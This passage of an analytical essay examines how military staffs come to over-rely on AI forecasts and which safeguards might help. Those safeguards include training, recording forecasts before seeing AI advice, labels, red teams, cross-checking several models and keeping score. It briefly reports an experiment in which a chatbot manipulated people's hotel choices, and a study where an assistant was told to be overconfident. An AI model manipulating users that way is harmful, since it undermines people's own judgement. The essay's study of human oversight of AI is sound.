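Staffs that use the same software may also start to think alike. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the variety of thought that helps people to recognise deception and surprise. Suppose that five allied headquarters each have a 30 per cent chance of believing a forged document. If their errors are independent, all five will believe it about once in 400 cases. If all five rely on the same model, and it fails to detect the forgery 30 per cent of the time, all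 five will believe it 30 per cent of the time. Real headquarters share training and intelligence, so their errors were never independent, but common software could bring the chance that all five are deceived closer to 30 per cent.

A stronger version of the argument is that planning software reflects one country's ideas about war. NATO's Maven, for example, comes from an American company that developed its system around American targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how developers could entrench such a preference by rewarding a system for decisions that agree with existing doctrine. The system may then perform poorly against an enemy with irregular tactics, which the doctrine was not written for. If asked for ten ways to recover the island, such a system might return ten air campaigns with different targets, which would give a commander less choice than a human staff's proposals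 for an air campaign, a blockade and a conference.

Human staffs have the same weakness, partly by design, because NATO teaches a common planning process so that officers from 32 countries can work together. Software might even widen the range of options, because an officer can ask it to plan by another country's doctrine, which few colleagues could do from memory. Allies can also build their own tools, as the French Army did with Berthier.

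The claim about national thinking is plausible but has less evidence than the other criticisms. The survey research found that language models default to Western opinions and tastes, but this does not show an American preference in military plans. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same crisis to 20 staffs from several countries, half of them with the software, and counting the different kinds of option each staff proposed.

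### What American rules cover

The best-known American rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. According to the Department of War, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Ringquist and Thompson note that this does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

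Under these rules, a drone that hunts for launchers on its own would need a special review by senior officials, but a program that ranks launchers for a human pilot or forecasts a concession in six weeks would not. The narrow scope was deliberate. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft study of 9,000 people, said at the time that autonomous weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon had separate, broader principles for responsible AI, but its projects have not always followed its AI guidelines closely.

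Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider the gap dangerous because decision-support software already influences decisions to kill. They attribute the gap to a mistaken belief that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. They want the directive to cover these systems and to make a named person accountable for each attack that involves them. This would change targeting significantly, but it would have less effect on the use of forecasts of how a cabinet will react to bombing, because such a forecast can influence a whole campaign without being tied to any one attack.

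On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. His memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also ordered standard methods for testing AI and a training curriculum that covers the technology's limitations. It did not call for extending the directive to decision support, so an update could comply fully and still leave decision support out. The deadline fell in early September. An opinion article published that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, still discussed what the update should contain, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished on time.

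Observers read the memorandum in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with the Biden-era policy it replaced and describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with the administration's approach in 2025 and sees more caution. The text supports both readings because it calls for faster adoption and also for reliable, controllable systems. Its clause on the accountability of commanders lists duties concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but does not mention a duty to question a forecast.

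Congress has done less. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the fiscal 2026 defence act provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places Directive 3000.09 at the centre of the argument over the armed forces' use of AI. The board created by the "AI-first" strategy can waive only requirements that are not in law, so it could not waive the directive if Congress wrote it into law. But the directive's rules would still be about weapons unless Congress also widened them.

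### Allied commitments

International commitments have a wider scope but less force. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration expressly covers decision support systems. Under one clause, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can make judgements suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how much training is enough.

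NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including traceability, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a similar policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in 2022. It requires the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs. The ministry added more detailed internal rules, known as JSP 936, in 2024. These policies cover AI in general, so they apply to planning tools as well as drones.

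An officer could follow all of them and still rely too heavily on a forecast. For example, an officer may meet the British requirement to understand a system's output without knowing how often its forecasts come true.

### What Chinese writers say about dependence

Americans who favor faster decisions often assume that rivals will accept more automation. The White House memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and Task & Purpose writes that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing humans with AI. If that is true, an American commander who stops to check the AI's analysis may lose to a rival who acts without checking.

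Chinese military writing gives a more mixed picture. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a strong reason to want machine advice, because its own publications have long criticized its officers. The well-known "five incapables" formula describes commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that did some of this for them would be attractive, but it would also give weak officers little practice.

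Chinese specialists have doubts about the software too. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles in which specialists worried that the PLA lacked good military data, that AI systems were not trustworthy enough, and that errors might escalate a conflict. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping also agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

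The journal articles weaken the assumption that Chinese commanders will follow machines without hesitation, although they do not set policy, and a government can invest heavily in a technology that its experts distrust. An American planner who still makes that assumption, without evidence about those commanders, may be misreading an adversary to justify tools that are meant to prevent such errors.

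### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Researchers could settle part of this dispute by finding out whether staffs with AI software consider fewer kinds of options, and whether officers who use it for two years become worse at planning without it. They could also use exercises to measure how often a staff acts too late because it checked its analysis, and how often it makes a mistake because it did not check.

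Even with those answers, people could disagree about how much risk is worth taking. In the invented figures below, a slow staff and a fast staff each run 100 operations.

| | Operations that start too late | Operations that misread the enemy | Total cost if both failures are equally bad | Total cost if a misreading is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow staff | 10 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Fast staff | 2 | 10 | 12 | 32 |

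The fast staff does better if the two failures are equally bad, but the slow staff does better if a misreading is more than 1.6 times as bad as a delay. Two generals who accept every number in the first two columns could therefore choose different staffs because they disagree about how much worse a misreading is.

The "AI-first" strategy makes both kinds of claim in one sentence when it ranks the risk of delay above the risk of imperfect alignment. It gives no estimate of how often either failure happens or how much harm it does. The harm probably also depends on the type of decision. An hour's delay can be fatal to a ship under missile attack, whereas the American and Israeli governments had weeks to question the forecast of an uprising in Iran. A commander could reasonably want the fast staff when defending the ship and the slow one when assessing the forecast.

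## Safeguards and the evidence for them

In the invented island case, the staff has weeks to question the forecast that air strikes will make the neighbour's leaders concede. Researchers and military writers have proposed several ways to use that time. Most experiments on these safeguards come from medicine or from paid volunteers online, so how well the safeguards would work in a headquarters is partly a guess. The simplest safeguard is for a commander to bar software from questions it has no record of answering well. This weakens the first premise, that commanders base plans on AI-generated analysis. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context their forces may use a system. The other safeguards assume that the staff uses AI-generated analysis.

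### Training

Training is meant to reduce over-reliance, the second premise, by teaching officers when a system is likely to be wrong. CSET wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass an examination and units to renew their certification regularly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also train the commanders who rely on the output. Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to do this because they control their users through doctrine and rigorous training.

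People who have taken a course on AI can still rely on it far too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result does not show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

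The military evidence is stronger for training people to doubt their own certainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. Before answering, a randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. That group's average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

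The improvement is real but small. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.25, better than either group. The officials took the survey straight after the reading, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasts. They also had no AI advice. Still, an officer who has learned that judgements colleagues call 90 per cent likely can prove right only 57 per cent of the time has a reason to check how often a machine's "80 per cent" judgements are right.

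### Deciding before seeing the advice

A staff can also reduce over-reliance by having each officer write down a forecast, with a probability, before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before accepting an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested different ways of presenting AI advice on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its advice and an explanation at once. Others saw the advice only after choosing their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button to request it.

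| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Answered correctly when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Answered correctly across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI did better still on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. The designs therefore seem to have made people reject some good advice as well. That trade-off is worthwhile for a staff if following the machine's errors would do much more harm than losing some of its help. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer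 deciding first over simply waiting.

Safeguards that require more effort from users do not always protect them better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people made choices, such as picking a hotel, while a chatbot tried to manipulate them. Without a warning, they chose what the chatbot was pushing 71.7 per cent of the time. A brief warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0 per cent, not significantly different from the rate without a warning. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of mental health emergencies in which forcing functions failed to correct for biased AI advice.

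When officers record their forecasts before seeing the machine's, the staff can also check later which were more accurate. This benefit does not depend on how officers react to the machine's advice. The method fails if officers look at the machine's answer early, or write "50 per cent" as a placeholder until they see it.

### Labels that stay with the judgement

A label is meant to keep a guess from being reported as fact as it moves up the chain of command. If it works, it would weaken the second premise and the part of the fourth that says nobody catches errors in time. In the island case, the label might list the system, the question it was asked, the probability, and the person who checked the answer. Every officer who rewrites the report would have to keep the label. The report about the Chinese ship had no label. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep logs and readable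 records of their reasoning, so that a reader can trace how a judgement was reached.

The closest test of a label comes from medicine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the advice contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the system's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. The trial tested the general figure and the case-by-case rating together, so it does not show which one helped. Military staff using an AI forecast about a foreign cabinet would usually have neither the general figure nor the rating.

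The wording of an AI system's output can also affect whether people adopt its bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased, as they were without AI. An intelligence report could likewise state that intercepted calls mention a cabinet dispute, without recommending more strikes.

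Labels become less effective if they appear on almost every paragraph. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that doctors can develop "alert fatigue" and that some studies found forcing functions made automation bias worse.

### Specialists and appointed critics

Regional and language specialists can catch errors before a plan fails, which weakens the fourth premise. Unit 8200's cuts show why these specialists also need a way to reach senior commanders. A staff could require a specialist on the neighbouring country to comment on every forecast about that country's leaders, and could send any objection to the commander unedited.

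Expertise only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Even the best group got more than half of those cases wrong, which suggests that specialists should also record their own view before seeing the AI's. Country specialists see far fewer similar cases than radiologists do, so they are probably more useful for spotting a mistranslated word than for predicting a concession.

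A red team is a group with orders to argue the enemy's side. It addresses mirror-imaging, one reason forecasts about people go wrong. Before the commander chooses a plan, the red team would play the neighbour's cabinet and write the strongest case for keeping the island.

Indirect evidence supports asking someone to make the opposite case. In the survey of NATO officials, some participants estimated the chance that a claim was true and others estimated the chance of its opposite. The two averages should have added up to 100 per cent but came to 110. Officials seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. A staff that asks only "Will they concede?" is therefore likely to overestimate the chance of a concession.

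That result supports asking both questions, but it does not show that red teams make forecasts more accurate. In 1976 a panel of outside experts called Team B challenged the CIA's assessments of Soviet military power, and the agency later revised its estimates. Many of Team B's claims proved exaggerated, so a forceful critic can also make an estimate less accurate. A red team also fails if it sits so far from the commander that nobody reads its work, or so close to the planners that it adopts their assumptions. Even a well-placed critic cannot make a leader listen, as the warnings before the Iran war showed.

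### Comparing several models

Asking models from several companies the same question is meant to make the analysis itself more accurate, which would weaken the third premise. If one model predicts a concession and another predicts resistance, the staff knows to look further. Agreement is much less informative because the models may all make the same mistake, since developers train them on much of the same public text and tune them in similar ways.

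*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula applied earlier to the 122 simulated commanders, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation would appear even with perfect forecasters, since two people who correctly give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads make the same error on every toss. But other tasks show a similar pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

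A second company's model may add little protection. Suppose two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*. The share of false claims that both accept is then:

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

| Error rate of each model | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

In this example, halving the error rate helps far more than choosing a less similar model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found the same in practice with 15 models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly.

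Diversity still has some value in forecasting. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on each of 113 questions. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself but was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were less like the others. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

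The doctors' traffic light also combined ratings from three model families, but this seems to offer only limited support for cross-checking. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. A mistaken belief about the neighbour's leaders that appears throughout the public record would be much harder for a second model to catch.

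*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) proposes giving each model different evidence to make their errors less alike. For example, one model could read intercepted calls while another reads the neighbour's newspapers. A staff could also ask a single model two opposite questions. If it gives an 80 per cent chance that the leaders will concede by week six and a 40 per cent chance that they will not, at least one figure is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use a similar check to find errors without knowing the right answers, but it misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

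### Keeping score after operations

Assessment after an operation can show how much trust a system deserves, which bears on the second premise, and whether an error about the enemy is still affecting plans, which bears on the fourth. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. CSET recommends that each unit have a responsible AI officer who records system flaws and user mistakes. None of these proposals has been tested in trials.

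A record of forecasts has to be long to be useful. Suppose a system attaches "80 per cent" to forecasts that come true only 57 per cent of the time. Over ten forecasts, it would still have about a 12 per cent chance of getting at least eight right and looking sound. Over 50 forecasts, its chance of getting at least 80 per cent right would be less than one in 500. No staff will see 50 governments decide whether to concede a war, but a staff can record many smaller forecasts about one government, such as whether that government will send fresh troops by Friday.

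### A list of assumptions for the island

Smaller forecasts can also give early warning that a plan is failing. In the island example, the machine's forecast is an 80 per cent chance that the leaders will concede within six weeks. Before the first strike, the staff could list the signs it expects to see if that forecast is right, and estimate how likely each sign would be if the leaders were going to hold out. The figures here are invented.

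| Assumption | Due by end of | If they will concede | If they will hold out | Overall probability | Observation that forces a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes destroy half the launchers | Week 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | Images show that more than half survive |
| The leaders privately offer talks | Week 3 | 90% | 30% | 78% | No offer reaches any of three named intermediaries |
| The leaders do not become more popular | Week 4 | 70% | 40% | 64% | Rallies for the government grow |
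| The leaders announce a withdrawal | Week 6 | – | – | 80% | No announcement |

The overall probability is a weighted average of the two columns before it, with weights of 80 and 20 per cent respectively. For the offer of talks, it is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent.

At the end of week 1, the strikes have destroyed most of the launchers, so the plan passes its first check. The estimated chance of a concession stays at 80 per cent, because this result was equally likely whether or not the adversary was going to concede. At the end of week 3, the adversary has made no offer, which triggers the alarm.

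Suppose the machine is right that 80 of 100 campaigns like this one would end in a concession. No offer would arrive by week 3 in eight of those 80 and in 14 of the other 20. This warning sign would therefore appear in 22 campaigns, only eight of which would end in a concession, so it lowers the chance of success from 80 to 36 per cent. If rallies for the government have also grown by week 4, the chance falls to 22 per cent, assuming the two signs are independent evidence.

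In the original story, the staff was still waiting for a concession in week 6, with two weeks of munitions left. With the list, it meets at the end of week 3, with five weeks of munitions left. It can then open talks, reduce the strikes or continue with a smaller aim, if it has prepared those options. The alarm should lead to a review, not an automatic halt, because stopping every time would end the eight campaigns that were about to succeed. The check also misses six campaigns in which the leaders offer talks but never concede, perhaps to gain time.

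The calculation depends on the staff's estimates. If their "90 per cent" estimate for an offer should have been 57 per cent, like the officials' in the survey, silence at week 3 would lower the chance of a concession only to 71 per cent. The missing offer should therefore trigger the review whatever the calculation gives. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. When they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. None of these experiments tested a complete list like this one. The staff can also defeat the list by treating a vague speech as an offer of talks, so someone outside the planning team should decide whether each event has happened.

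### Costs

Every check takes time, so commanders should reserve the slow ones for decisions that can wait a day or two, such as whether to start or continue a campaign.

Checks can also become a formality. An officer who has to fill in a list for every plan may copy the last one, assign each assumption a 95 per cent probability, and choose observations too vague to trigger a review. A short list with a few observations that could show an assumption to be false is more useful than a long one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that excessive disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so officers may look for ways around the most effective checks.

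Disagreement can confuse people as well as make them think. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven participants wrote that AI advice had encouraged them to think. Six reported confusion or discomfort when the system offered conflicting options, and one called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A commander who receives forecasts from three models, a specialist and a red team may have the same complaint, so someone has to explain why the forecasts differ.

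Finally, repeated warnings about AI could turn over-reliance into algorithm aversion, in which staff ignore the tools and lose their help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even though the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. The record of forecasts also helps protect against this aversion, because it can show officers where the machine has done better than they have.
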